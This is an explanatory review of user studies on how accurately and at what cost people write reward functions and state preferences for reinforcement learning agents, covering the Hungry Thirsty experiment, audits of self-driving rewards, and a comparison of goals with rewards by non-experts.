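# The cost and accuracy of human reward specification and preference elicitation

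## What does it mean to specify a reward, and how are accuracy and cost measured?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment (such as a car's position on the road or the arrangement of pieces on a chessboard), takes an action, and arrives in a new state. The reward function assigns each step a number, called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, which is its way of choosing actions in each state, to make the total reward as large as possible.

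Somebody has to supply that rule, and for most tasks outside games nobody knows the correct reward function in advance. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, complain that treatments of the subject often take it as given. Reward specification means stating an objective as a reward function. Preference elicitation means getting a person to state preferences, usually by comparing or ranking behaviours, so that a program can work out an objective from the answers. The work often involves two people, whom Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) describe in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*. A domain expert knows what good behaviour looks like but typically lacks the training to write a reward function, so a practitioner who knows reinforcement learning has to write one that captures what the expert wants. Most of the evidence on how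 well people do this, and what it costs them, comes from small user studies.

### How a reward function ranks behaviour

One recorded run of behaviour, a sequence of states and actions, is a trajectory. Its return is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly later rewards lose weight. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives twenty steps late adds only about 1.2 to the return, so the agent does better to take a reward of 2 immediately. At γ = 0.99, with the same reward function, the late reward adds about 8.2, so the agent should wait. One trajectory ranks above another if its return is higher, so the ranking depends on both the reward function and the discount factor. When outcomes are random, the comparison uses the expected return, which is the average of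 the possible returns weighted by their probabilities.

A small driving example appears both in Muslimani and colleagues' paper and in the lecture slides of Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. A safe drive to the destination has a return of 10, staying parked has a return of 0, and a crash has a return of −50. Those numbers put the three outcomes in the order that anybody would choose. Now add a gamble, a drive that ends safely nine times in ten and in a crash the tenth time. Its expected return is

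0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 9 − 5 = 4.

The gamble therefore ranks above staying parked, so an agent with only those two options should take it. Most people would almost certainly leave the car parked, though neither source includes a survey on this.

The returns are in the right order, but the gaps between them are wrong. With the other two returns fixed, the penalty for a crash would have to exceed 90 before the gamble had a lower expected return than staying parked. Knox, Allievi and colleagues turn this into a general test. They find the indifference point, the probability of success at which a gamble and the safe option have the same expected return, and compare it with the risk that people would accept. Here the indifference point is five in six, so the reward function favours driving over parking for any driver who crashes on fewer than one trip in six.

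A designer can get even the order of outcomes wrong while choosing rewards that each look reasonable. In another of Knox's examples, a car earns +1 for each step of progress and −1 for a crash. A drive with four steps of progress and then a crash has a return of 3, while a car that never moves has a return of 0, so the crash ranks above staying still.

### Two routes from a person to a reward function

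The direct way to specify a reward is to write the reward function, which in practice means picking the features of a situation that matter and putting a number on each. In *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025), people assigned points in a grid of facts and actions, such as 50 points for ending the task while the robot is holding the suitcase. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* that Markovian reward functions, whose reward depends only on the current step, cannot express some tasks.

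The other method is to learn the reward function from comparisons. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. The person picked the better clip, called them equal, or declined to compare them. The researchers fitted a reward model, which is a learned reward function, to these answers. The agent trained on the model's current output while people compared new clips of its behaviour.

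To get from choices to numbers, the program needs an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

R(A) is the sum of the rewards that the reward model assigns to the steps of clip A, and exp is the exponential function. The probability of choosing A depends only on the difference between the two clips' sums. It is 50% when the sums are equal, 73% when A's sum is higher by 1, 88% when it is higher by 2, and over 99% when it is higher by 5. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other.

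To fit the reward model, the program computes the probability that the formula gives to the person's actual choice in each recorded answer, and takes the negative logarithm of that probability as a penalty. A probability of 73% gives a penalty of 0.31, and a probability of 27% gives a penalty of 1.31. The program adjusts the reward model to reduce the total penalty over all answers. It counts an answer of "equal" as half a choice for each clip and leaves out pairs that the person could not compare. The plain formula implies that people almost never err when one clip is far better, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which caps the predicted probability at 95%.

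In the driving example, if everyone picks the parked car over the crash every time, the formula fits their answers equally well with the crash at −50 or −90, because both values predict that choice with near-certainty. Yet which value is used determines whether the agent takes the gamble. Comparisons between sure outcomes give the order of the rewards, but they give the distances between them only to the extent that the options are close enough for people's choices to vary.

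Researchers also disagree about what R should be. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge a clip less by the sum of its rewards than by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. *RENEW* (2026), which applies human comparisons to an agent's learned model of its environment, still uses the sum of rewards.

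### Scoring accuracy

The strictest measure of a finished reward function is validity. A reward function is valid if the behaviour that maximises it also gets the best score on the intended task. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to each write a reward function for an agent that has to find food and water on a small grid. They then used value iteration, which computes a near-optimal policy from the rules of the environment, to find one policy for each participant's reward function and one for the true score, the number of time steps without hunger. They ran each policy for 100 test episodes and called the reward function valid if the two policies did equally well on the true score. Value iteration involves no trial-and-error learning, so bad luck in training cannot explain a failure.

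However, validity is binary, so a reward function that slightly reduces performance fails just as one that ruins the task does. Even when a reward function passes, a real learning algorithm may still fail to find the good behaviour. The procedure also needs an environment small enough to solve. Rani and colleagues call an objective correct for a target trajectory if that trajectory is among the optimal ones. Under this definition, a reward of zero for everything is correct, because it makes every behaviour optimal. This is one reason to record separately, as they do, whether a correct specification also allows behaviour that the person did not ask for.

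A more practical measure is to train agents on the reward function and score them on the task. The score reflects everything that validity leaves out, including factors unrelated to the person who wrote the function, such as the training algorithm. Booth and colleagues trained agents on the same reward function with two standard algorithms, ten runs each. The average cumulative score was 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. Researchers who used only A2C would have judged the reward function worthless. Muslimani and colleagues guarded against this by averaging over three algorithms, 18 combinations of settings and ten random seeds, or 540 training runs for each reward function. That many runs is feasible on a four-by-four grid but not for a large robot or language model.

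A reward function can also be checked without training, by having a person rank a set of trajectories and comparing that ranking with the order of their returns. Knox and colleagues point out in their work on driving that a single reversed pair shows a flaw, though it does not show how serious the flaw is. Muslimani and colleagues' Trajectory Alignment Coefficient summarizes the agreement as one number between −1 and 1. Such a score depends on which trajectories are in the set, and it misses any fault that none of them reveals. It also gives every pair equal weight. In the driving example, the safe drive, the gamble, the parked car and the crash make six pairs, and the reward function orders five of them as a cautious person would. The sixth counts no more than the others, although there the reward function ranks a drive with a one-in-ten chance of crashing above staying parked.

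Researchers also measure accuracy on the second route by the share of correct comparisons. This is how often a person picks the clip with the higher true return, or how often a reward model predicts the person's choice. Guessing gets half of the pairs right, so 60% is a weak result. A near-tie counts as much as a pair where one clip is disastrous, unless the researchers weight the pairs. Fluri, Lang and Abate (2024), in *The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, show that a reward model with low error on its data can still produce a policy with large regret, mainly because training pushes the agent into behaviour that the data did not cover. They also prove that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low worst-case regret, so an extremely high share of correct comparisons is informative, but a moderately good one is cause for concern.

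Three of these four measures, as researchers usually apply them, need a true reward or task score to check against. Experimenters supply one by choosing the objective themselves, explaining it to participants, and counting departures from it as errors. This is a reasonable way to run an experiment, but it tests whether people can express an objective they were given, which the experimenters could already state without their help. Booth and colleagues list this as a limitation, because specifying the true score is itself hard for many tasks. Christiano and colleagues evaluated their method in two ways. Where a reward function existed, they hid it from the agent and used it afterwards to score the agent. Where none existed, which is the case their method is meant for, they could only ask a person how well the behaviour met a goal stated in words.

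Comparing rankings requires only a person's preferences, but it treats that person's ranking as the standard, so any mistake in the ranking affects the score. Muslimani and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their coefficient. In their experiment with 11 practitioners, the "domain expert's" ranking of 12 trajectories came from the task's known score, not from a person who could be wrong. Real tasks also have several stakeholders. A self-driving car affects its passengers, its maker, pedestrians and regulators, and Knox and colleagues reported in 2021 that they had found no research on ways to measure how well a reward function serves such a group.

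### Counting the cost

Elicitation cost is the human time, effort and pay needed to obtain preferences. Writing a reward function has the same kinds of costs. The most obvious is completion time, which is easy to record but also easy to measure incompletely. Muslimani and colleagues timed practitioners as they chose between reward functions, but acknowledge that their comparison did not include the time an expert takes to produce the ranking behind the coefficient.

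Papers on learning from comparisons often report the number of questions instead. Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons for each of their simulated robot tasks. Their contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer each one, which adds up to 35 to 58 minutes per task. Across all their experiments with real people, the range was 30 minutes to 5 hours. The number of questions is a poor measure for comparing methods, however, because some kinds of question take longer to answer than others. Christiano and colleagues gathered about a hundred times as many answers as earlier work that asked people to compare whole trajectories, but used less than ten times as much human time. Neither the number of questions nor the answering time includes the work of deciding what to ask or writing the instructions.

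The standard measure of effort is the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that Sandra Hart developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. People rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. A weighted average of these ratings gives the workload score. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) calls it the de facto method for finding out how hard a task was, but the HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025) rates it at 38% on a checklist of good practice in developing such scales. The score is self-reported, so a person who finds a task easy because they have misunderstood it will report a low workload. It also excludes the effort of anyone who did not fill in the form, which in a study of practitioners means the domain expert. Researchers also change the response range. Rani and colleagues used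 0 to 20 and Muslimani and colleagues used 1 to 7, so scores from the two studies cannot be compared directly.

Pay is the only cost measure already in money. Booth and colleagues paid 40 dollars for a one-hour session, with a 10-dollar bonus for the ten best agents, and Rani and colleagues paid people recruited online 18.50 dollars an hour. These sums reflect what it takes to recruit study volunteers. Booth and colleagues' experts were all students except for one postdoctoral researcher, and an hour of a surgeon's or senior engineer's time costs much more.

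## How often do experts write rewards that fail to describe the task?

Most practitioners write a reward function, train an agent, watch what it does, and then adjust the numbers in the function. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 people from two large companies' AI research divisions and two American universities who had all designed a reward function in the previous year. Twenty-two (92%) had refined their latest one by trial and error. Eighteen judged it by watching the agent after training, and only two used it to score example trajectories, a check that requires no training.

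Thirteen respondents had changed the reward function to get learning past a plateau, and seven had changed it to close a loophole. Closing a loophole corrects the description of the task, but a change made to get past a plateau makes the task easier to learn, often through reward shaping. Shaping means adding rewards for behaviour that the designer expects to lead to success, and fifteen of the 24 respondents had done it. It is risky because training maximises the total reward, so an agent may do best by collecting the added rewards and never finishing the task.

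### Four numbers for a hungry agent

Booth and colleagues used a task called Hungry Thirsty, adapted from 2009 work by Singh, Lewis and Barto, to find out how often experts write rewards that fail to describe the task. The task takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. An episode lasts 200 steps, and on each step the agent moves, eats or drinks. Eating ends hunger for one step, but it works only at the food and only while the agent is not thirsty. Thirst returns with a 10% chance on each step, and only drinking at the water ends it. The score is the number of steps without hunger.

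A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, always in the same order here:

(hungry and thirsty, hungry but not thirsty, fed but thirsty, fed and not thirsty)

One correct answer is (0, 0, 1, 1), which gives a reward of 1 for each step without hunger, the same as the score. Every algorithm available in the study could learn from it, so nobody needed to shape the reward.

The 30 participants each had an hour to choose the four numbers, a learning algorithm and its settings, and had to train at least three agents. During training, a notebook showed the true score, the return under the participant's own reward function, and a map of where the agent spent its time. After 55 minutes, participants submitted their best combination. They had tried an average of 4.1 different reward functions, and 97% of participants had shaped their rewards.

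Booth and colleagues then tested whether each submitted reward function was valid. The answer depended heavily on where the food and water were.

| Grid | Participants | Valid with food and water at adjacent corners | Valid with food and water at opposite corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 × 4 | 18 | 15 | 10 |
| Both | 30 | 25 (83%) | 14 (47%) |

The researchers switched to the smaller grid after watching the first 12 participants struggle. Overall, 16 of the 30 participants (53%) wrote a reward function that fails to describe the task in at least the hardest layout. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 36% to 70%.

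Some features of the study made failure more likely than it would be at work. A full training run took between 3 and 11 minutes, so an hour allowed only a handful. Each new agent got a random layout, and food and water land at opposite corners in 4 of the 12 possible placements, so someone who trained only three agents had about a 30% chance of never seeing such a layout. The 10-dollar bonus went to the agents with the highest scores over the whole of training, which encourages people to look for rewards that speed up learning. Some participants were also experts only in a loose sense, since seven were undergraduates and passing an in-depth course on reinforcement learning was enough to qualify.

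Other features made the task far easier than real reward design, yet more than half of the participants still failed. They knew exactly what the score was and could watch it on a graph. They had only four numbers to set, and could have copied the score directly into them.

### Scoring states instead of adding up rewards

Participants talked aloud while they worked, and the researchers sorted their comments into themes. Most (83%) set the rewards by judging how good each state was, giving the best state the highest reward, the worst the lowest, and the other two values in between. Only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time or how often the agent would be in each state.

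Participant P25 gave 1 to being fed and not thirsty and −1 to being hungry and thirsty. P25 thought it better to be free of thirst than free of hunger, so gave 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty and −0.35 to being fed but thirsty. This is a sensible ranking of moments, but it fails as a reward function because the best behaviour under it is to stand at the water and drink forever.

Some simplified arithmetic, which is not in the paper, shows why. An agent that stays at the water is hungry but not thirsty, and earns about 0.3 a step. Now suppose that it walks to food nine steps away, the longest distance on the small grid. Assume that it gets there without becoming thirsty, eats for ten steps, and walks back hungry and thirsty:

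(9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1.0 + 9 × (−1.0)) / 28 = 3.7 / 28 ≈ 0.13

The trip earns less than half as much reward per step as staying put. Even that assumes a lucky trip, because the agent has only a 39% chance of walking nine steps without becoming thirsty. The agent that never eats therefore earns more reward, even though its true score is zero.

Understanding the problem did not always prevent it. Participant P23 said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a mistake, because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. Yet P23's own reward function, (−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0), gives 0.5 for that state. The function is valid when food and water are at adjacent corners and invalid when they are at opposite corners. The same arithmetic gives about 0.71 a step for a favourable trip to food three steps away, compared with 0.5 for staying at the water. At nine steps,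 the trip gives about 0.50 a step, so any bad luck with thirst makes staying the better choice. Whether the reward for not being thirsty is too high therefore depends on the distance to the food, which is hard for a designer to see without doing the calculation.

Booth and colleagues name this neglect of accumulated reward as the main cause of invalid reward functions, and note that Knox and Stone found a similar short-sightedness in non-experts in 2015. The explanation is plausible, and the arithmetic supports it for P25, but it rests on an interpretation of what people said. It also cannot be the full explanation, because 25 participants scored states this way and only 16 failed, so at least nine of them reached a valid reward function anyway. Teaching half of the participants to think about accumulated reward would be a better test of the cause.

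P23's case is also relevant to interpreting a reward function that someone else wrote. If the function was checked only in some layouts, it is evidence of what the designer wanted but may be wrong in others. A method called inverse reward design is based on this assumption.

### Fitting the reward to the algorithm

Trial and error has a second cost. A designer who tests reward functions with one algorithm may pick the one that happens to suit it. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data and fails on new data. They define a learning context as an algorithm, its settings and an environment. Reward function r₁ is overfit to the contexts D₁ if there is another reward function r₂ such that

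M(r₁, D₁) > M(r₂, D₁) but M(r₁, D) < M(r₂, D).

M is the average true score of the trained agents, and D is the wider range of contexts in which somebody might use the reward function. Agents trained with r₁ score higher than those trained with the other reward function in the contexts the designer tested, but lower on average across D.

To measure how much this matters, the researchers trained agents with 5,196 reward functions using Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the return of each action in each state. They varied the discount factor and the learning rate, which sets how much each new experience changes the estimates. They also used four algorithms to train agents on each of 107 reward functions that participants had written, all valid in the easy layouts. They ranked the reward functions by true score in every setting and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which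 is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

| Settings compared | Reward functions | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
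| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

These numbers are very low. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.07 means that two settings agree on which of two reward functions is better about 53 or 54 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

Luck probably explains part of the disorder, since each average came from only ten training runs. The researchers' repeat runs support this. Over 30 new runs with each algorithm, the reward function that had scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C averaged about 139,000 with DDQN and 15,000 with A2C. The difference is still ninefold, but much smaller than in the first runs.

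In the repeats, the reward function (−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5) was the best at a discount factor of 0.99 and also did well at lower ones. Over 1,000 new runs at 0.8, it averaged about 107,000, while the function that had come first at 0.8 averaged about 88,000. At 0.5, it was roughly level with the function that had come first. It gives one reward for being fed and another for being hungry, regardless of thirst, so it is the true score on a different scale. Among the 107 functions from participants, the true score itself, (0, 0, 1, 1), came first with both PPO and A2C. At the higher learning rate, however, the rescaled version averaged about 54,000, while the best function averaged about 77,000.

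The researchers also tested for overfitting by training agents on every reward function that each participant had tried, using DDQN, PPO and A2C at standard settings. They counted a participant as having overfit if a discarded function beat the submitted one by at least 20,000 points with any of the three algorithms. Of the 22 participants who had tried several functions and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfit. For example, participant P20 discarded a function that scored 138,092 with DDQN, or about 28 fed steps per episode, and submitted one that scored 1,031, or about one fed step in every five episodes.

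The 68% deserves some scepticism. The scores add up over 5,000 episodes, so a gap of 20,000 is only four steps per 200-step episode. A participant who tried four functions also gave the test nine chances to find a better one, because each of the three discarded functions ran with three algorithms. More importantly, the researchers did not use the participants' own algorithms and settings. They therefore could not check the first half of their definition, that the submitted function was better where the participant had tested it. What they found is that many people threw away a reward function that would have served them better elsewhere. When they compared averages over the three algorithms instead, the share fell to 11 of 24 (46%). (That count leaves out six participants whose functions failed even in the easy layouts, although the main results imply five.)

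Booth and colleagues recommend writing two reward functions, one to define the task and one to help the algorithm learn. Researchers could then tune the second without changing the first, which they would use to compare algorithms.

### Published reward functions for self-driving cars

An hour's work on a toy grid is weak evidence of how well professionals write rewards when they can take months. Knox and colleagues instead collected 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, mostly from leading robotics and machine learning venues, and examined ten in detail, usually with help from the researchers who wrote them. Driving has no agreed true score, so they could not test whether the reward functions were valid, and they wrote eight sanity checks to apply to them. Failing any of the first four reveals a fault in the reward function, and failing any of the other four is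 a warning.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards encourage a way of driving, with no guarantee that the best behaviour stays the same | 13 of 19 clearly used shaping; none of the 8 of these examined in detail discussed such a guarantee |
| Preference order | A trajectory that people clearly think worse has a higher return | 7 of 9 |
| Risk tolerance | Driving has a higher return than staying parked at a crash rate that people would reject | 9 of 9 |
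| Learnable loopholes | Trained agents show a bad habit that the reward encourages | No blatant case, one mild one |
| Missing attributes | An outcome that matters has no effect on the reward | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Two parts of the reward measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial and error | The designer tuned the reward to improve the agent's performance | All 8 whose authors described their process |
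| Incomplete description | The publication omits part of the problem, such as the discount factor | 9 of 10 |

For the preference check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten publications. In seven of those nine, the crash had the higher return.

In a 2019 reward function by Min, Kim and Huh, a collision subtracts 10 and driving at the top permitted speed adds 1 on every step, so ten fast steps offset a crash. The penalty looks severe next to the reward for a single step, just as P25's numbers look sensible side by side, but in both cases the problem appears only when the rewards are added up. Knox and colleagues analysed the formulas, not the designers' reasoning, so the resemblance does not prove that the designers made the same mistake.

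The two reward functions that passed this check failed the next one, which concerns risk. One of them, by Isele and colleagues, is for crossing an intersection. It gives 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. Waiting until the 20-second limit therefore costs 1. Ignoring the small time cost of the crossing itself, the indifference point p follows from

1 × p − 10 × (1 − p) = −1, so p = 9/11.

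Driving has a higher return than waiting for any car that crashes on fewer than about 18% of its attempts. Knox and colleagues convert such probabilities into distances:

distance per collision = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip

The fraction is the number of successful trips per crash, and the 0.5 is the half trip before the crash. When p = 9/11, the total is five trip lengths per collision. The paper compares these distances with estimates for human drivers, including a rough one for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, driving scores higher than not driving for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as those teenagers.

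A reasonable defence of mild crash penalties is that agents crash constantly early in training, so a large penalty can teach them never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen. They propose keeping a realistic penalty in the true reward function and using temporary shaping that starts with a small penalty and raises it to the true value as the agent improves. They object that the publications did not make this separation, so a reader cannot tell which values were chosen to define good driving and which to help the agent learn.

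The analysis has other weak points. All the returns are estimates, and they assume a 1 km trip where a publication gave too little information. One of the nine tasks was a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The researchers also added up rewards without discounting, although nearly all the publications used discounting in training. Discounting would usually make the reward functions look worse, because at 0.99 per tenth of a second, a crash 30 seconds ahead counts for only about 5% of its penalty. None of these weaknesses is likely to eliminate a 2,000-fold gap. The counts describe what the reward functions would favour if an algorithm optimised them perfectly, not how often the trained cars crashed.

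The driving study avoids several limitations of the grid study, because publishing researchers designed the rewards it examined for a realistic task, without a one-hour deadline. But it covers only one field, up to about 2020, and the two studies are not independent, because Knox, Allievi and Stone worked on both.

### More recent evidence

Nobody appears to have directly replicated the 30-person study. The closest follow-up is an experiment by Muslimani and colleagues in a modified version of Hungry Thirsty, where 11 practitioners chose between ready-made reward functions, some of which were deliberately short-sighted. Because the practitioners didn't have to write reward functions themselves, the experiment cannot confirm or correct the 53% figure.

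Language models now write many reward functions, but the problem remains. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) reports that a model often did no better with an extremely detailed description of the intended reward than with none.

The best new evidence on rewards outside toy tasks comes from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic. The paper mainly compares methods in which language models write and revise reward functions, but it also examines the reward functions that come with popular benchmarks. On HumanoidBench, a set of simulated tasks for a human-shaped robot, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and two raters judged all nine unnatural. On its own this is weak evidence, because the raters were two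 of the researchers and they gave the lowest possible score for naturalness in 70 of their 73 ratings on this benchmark.

A second test is much more convincing because it doesn't depend on a rater's taste or an accident of training. The researchers scripted two absurd behaviours by hand, hopping while facing backwards and rocking in place. Both earned about as much of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling as the nine trained policies had, so the reward functions do not describe walking and crawling as people understand them.

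In Assistax, a benchmark for robots that care for patients, a policy for scratching an itch earned a good score even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The main reward did not include the patient's comfort. The benchmark has a separate reward for what patients prefer, and the policy did poorly on it.

These failures do not establish a failure rate, and some benchmarks did better. The correlation between raters' judgments of whether the robot had completed the task and the benchmark's score was 0.78 on Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks such as pressing a button, and 0.26 on HumanoidBench. The researchers suggest that raters struggle to judge some outcomes from video, such as contact force or the forward speed of a robot with a strange gait, so rater error may explain some of that gap.

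## How well do people without AI training specify rewards and goals?

In the main experiment by Rani and colleagues, people without AI expertise specified rewards correctly more than twice as often as goals. A goal is a list of facts that should be true when a robot finishes. Goals might seem easier to get right, since specialists often get reward functions wrong, goals need no numbers, and people talk about goals every day. Rani and colleagues expected people to specify goals more accurately than rewards, in less time and with less effort, but they were right only about the time and effort.

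### What goals and rewards can express

Given a goal, a planning program looks for the shortest series of actions that makes every listed fact true at the same time, regardless of what happens along the way. In the study's reward grid, each cell holds the points the robot earns for taking a certain action while a certain fact is true. Each action earns the total for all the facts that are true at that moment.

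Goals are more limited than reward functions. Suppose a robot passes through the kitchen on its way to the hall, although it could have gone straight to the hall. No goal reproduces this trip, because the shortest plan skips the kitchen, but a reward function can give points for visiting the kitchen.

Rani and colleagues also argue that anyone with a correct goal can turn it into a correct reward function by giving points for each goal fact that is true when the task ends. This works only if the discount factor is close to 1, which they do not mention. For example, if two goal facts are worth 50 points each and the discount factor is 0.9, a robot that ends the task now with one fact true earns 50 points. If it takes seven more steps to make both true, it earns 100 × 0.9⁷, or about 48 points, so it earns more by stopping early.

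A specification can also be looser or longer than it needs to be. It is underspecified if other behaviours score as well under it as the intended one. For example, a self-driving car might be meant to charge its battery and then deliver a passenger. If it earns points only once both tasks are done, and either order takes the same number of steps, it can score just as well by delivering the passenger first.

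An overspecified objective singles out the intended behaviour but includes more than it needs to, either more facts in a goal or more non-zero cells in a reward grid. For example, if a goal already includes "the suitcase is on the floor of the storage room", adding "the robot's hand is empty" changes nothing. Overspecification at worst rules out some good solutions, whereas underspecification can lead to behaviour that nobody wanted.

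### The main experiment

The researchers built three simulated tasks: a robot moving a suitcase around a workspace, a robot stacking blocks on a table, and a self-driving car that has to carry a passenger and keep its battery charged. Each task had about six or seven facts and four or five actions, so participants stating a goal chose from a short list, while those specifying rewards had a grid of roughly 24 to 35 cells. All the tasks were deterministic, so the same action in the same state always had the same result.

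Thirty people took part through Prolific, a website that recruits study volunteers. Fifteen wrote specifications and a different 15 interpreted them. Everyone used both goals and rewards in all three tasks, in random order, so the study could compare the two formats within the same people. Five of the writers had taken an AI course, and one claimed to be an expert.

Participants first watched a demonstration of how a goal or a set of rewards relates to a robot's behaviour. They then watched a video of a target behaviour and wrote a specification that would produce it. The researchers checked each goal against a list of required facts, and allowed extra facts if they were true at the end. For each reward function, they used value iteration to compute the best trajectory and compared it with the video.

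Of the 45 goals, 8 (18%) were correct, compared with 21 of the 45 reward functions (47%). The scoring slightly favoured reward functions, because it counted underspecified reward functions as correct but underspecified goals as wrong. Excluding the four underspecified reward functions still leaves 17 correct ones, compared with 8 correct goals.

Most of the wrong goals listed too many conditions. A participant might include "the robot is holding the suitcase" because the robot carries it for much of the video, although it puts the suitcase down before the end. No plan can achieve a goal that requires the robot to be holding the suitcase and to have put it down. Rani and colleagues conclude that people were describing the procedure rather than the final state. Including intermediate steps does little harm in a reward function, because the robot can collect points for picking up the suitcase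 along the way.

The paper reports these errors carelessly. Its results table labels every wrong goal as a subset of the correct one, but the text attributes 75% of the wrong goals to incorrect additions. The text also gives the share that left facts out as 0.027%, which is impossible with 37 wrong goals. The intended figure is probably a proportion of 0.027, or one goal in 37.

Of the 29 correct answers, 22 were overspecified, 4 were underspecified and only 3 were as short as possible. The researchers had also expected underspecification to be the more common flaw.

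The paper reports no significance test for the lead of rewards over goals. A simple test that treats all 45 answers as independent gives a p-value of about 0.003, but somebody who misunderstands goals will probably get all three answers wrong. Counting each person's three answers as one gives about 0.09. The right value is probably in between, so the lead may well be real, but 15 people are too few to be sure. Rani and colleagues say that non-experts are better at writing rewards than researchers generally assume, but more than half of the reward functions were wrong, even though the tasks were chosen to be easy to understand.

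### Time and effort

Participants took an average of 82 seconds to specify a goal and 149 seconds to specify a reward function. The paper doesn't give the unit, but it must be seconds, because if it were minutes, each participant would have spent more than 11 hours on the six answers.

On a scale from 0 to 20, participants rated the mental demand of specifying goals at 9.4 on average and of specifying rewards at 12.7. Rani and colleagues present these numbers as overall cognitive load, but their supplementary table shows that they cover only one of the six scales of the NASA Task Load Index. Effort, frustration and time pressure were also each about two points higher for rewards, while physical demand hardly differed.

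On the sixth scale, participants rated how well they thought they did. The average was 14.2 for goals and 10.2 for rewards. The paper does not state which end of the scale means success, but the high end probably does, because the highest average in any of the studies, 17.3, came from people who were interpreting goals and got 93% of them right. If so, participants felt more successful with goals, even though they got goals wrong more often than rewards. Thirteen of the 15 also said that goals were easier to specify. A designer who chose between the two methods by asking users would pick goals and, in this experiment, get fewer correct specifications.

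### Two follow-up experiments

The researchers then tried to find out why goals had done so badly. In the first follow-up, five new people did all three tasks, using videos with added animations to show which facts became false as the robot acted. In the second, 15 new people did only a version of the suitcase task. They gave points for facts alone, without linking them to actions, which made the reward format more like a goal.

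The last column of the table is the mean time divided by the share of correct answers, which gives a rough estimate of the time spent per correct specification. This column is not in the paper.

| Experiment | People | Correct goals | Correct rewards | Mean seconds (goals / rewards) | Seconds per correct answer (goals / rewards) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 15 | 8 of 45 (18%) | 21 of 45 (47%) | 82 / 149 | 461 / 318 |
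| Animations | 5 | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 15 (67%) | 93 / 167 | 127 / 250 |
| Points for facts only | 15 | 10 of 15 (67%) | 10 of 15 (67%) | 84 / 120 | 126 / 180 |

In the main experiment, rewards took longer to write than goals but cost less per correct answer. In both follow-ups, goals were about as accurate as rewards and clearly cheaper. Which method is cheaper therefore depends on whether people understand what a goal is, and a small change to a video may be enough to teach them.

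The animations are a plausible cause of the improvement, because they address the exact mistake people had been making. But the size of the effect is very uncertain. The researchers did not randomly assign people to see the animations. They compared five new people with the earlier 15, and each new person's three answers make up 20 percentage points of the new group's score, which is as large as the entire rise in correct rewards.

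The second follow-up is another reason for caution, because goal accuracy rose to 67% there too, although the paper mentions the animations only for the first follow-up. Perhaps the suitcase task is easier than the other two, or these 15 people were better at it. Readers cannot check because the paper does not break down the main results by task.

In Rani and colleagues' second follow-up, where people gave points for facts alone, reward accuracy was higher than in the main experiment (67% versus 47%) and people were faster. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that linking points to actions helps people and that giving points for facts alone is harder. Rewards lost their lead over goals because goals improved more. The data do support a difference in time, since writing rewards took between 42% and 81% longer than writing goals in all three groups.

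### Reading a specification

The other 15 people in the main experiment saw a correct goal or reward grid and had to choose which of three videos matched it. They chose correctly for 42 of 45 goals (93%) and 41 of 45 reward grids (91%). The times were similar, at 83 and 91 seconds, and so was the mental demand. Most still said goals were easier to interpret.

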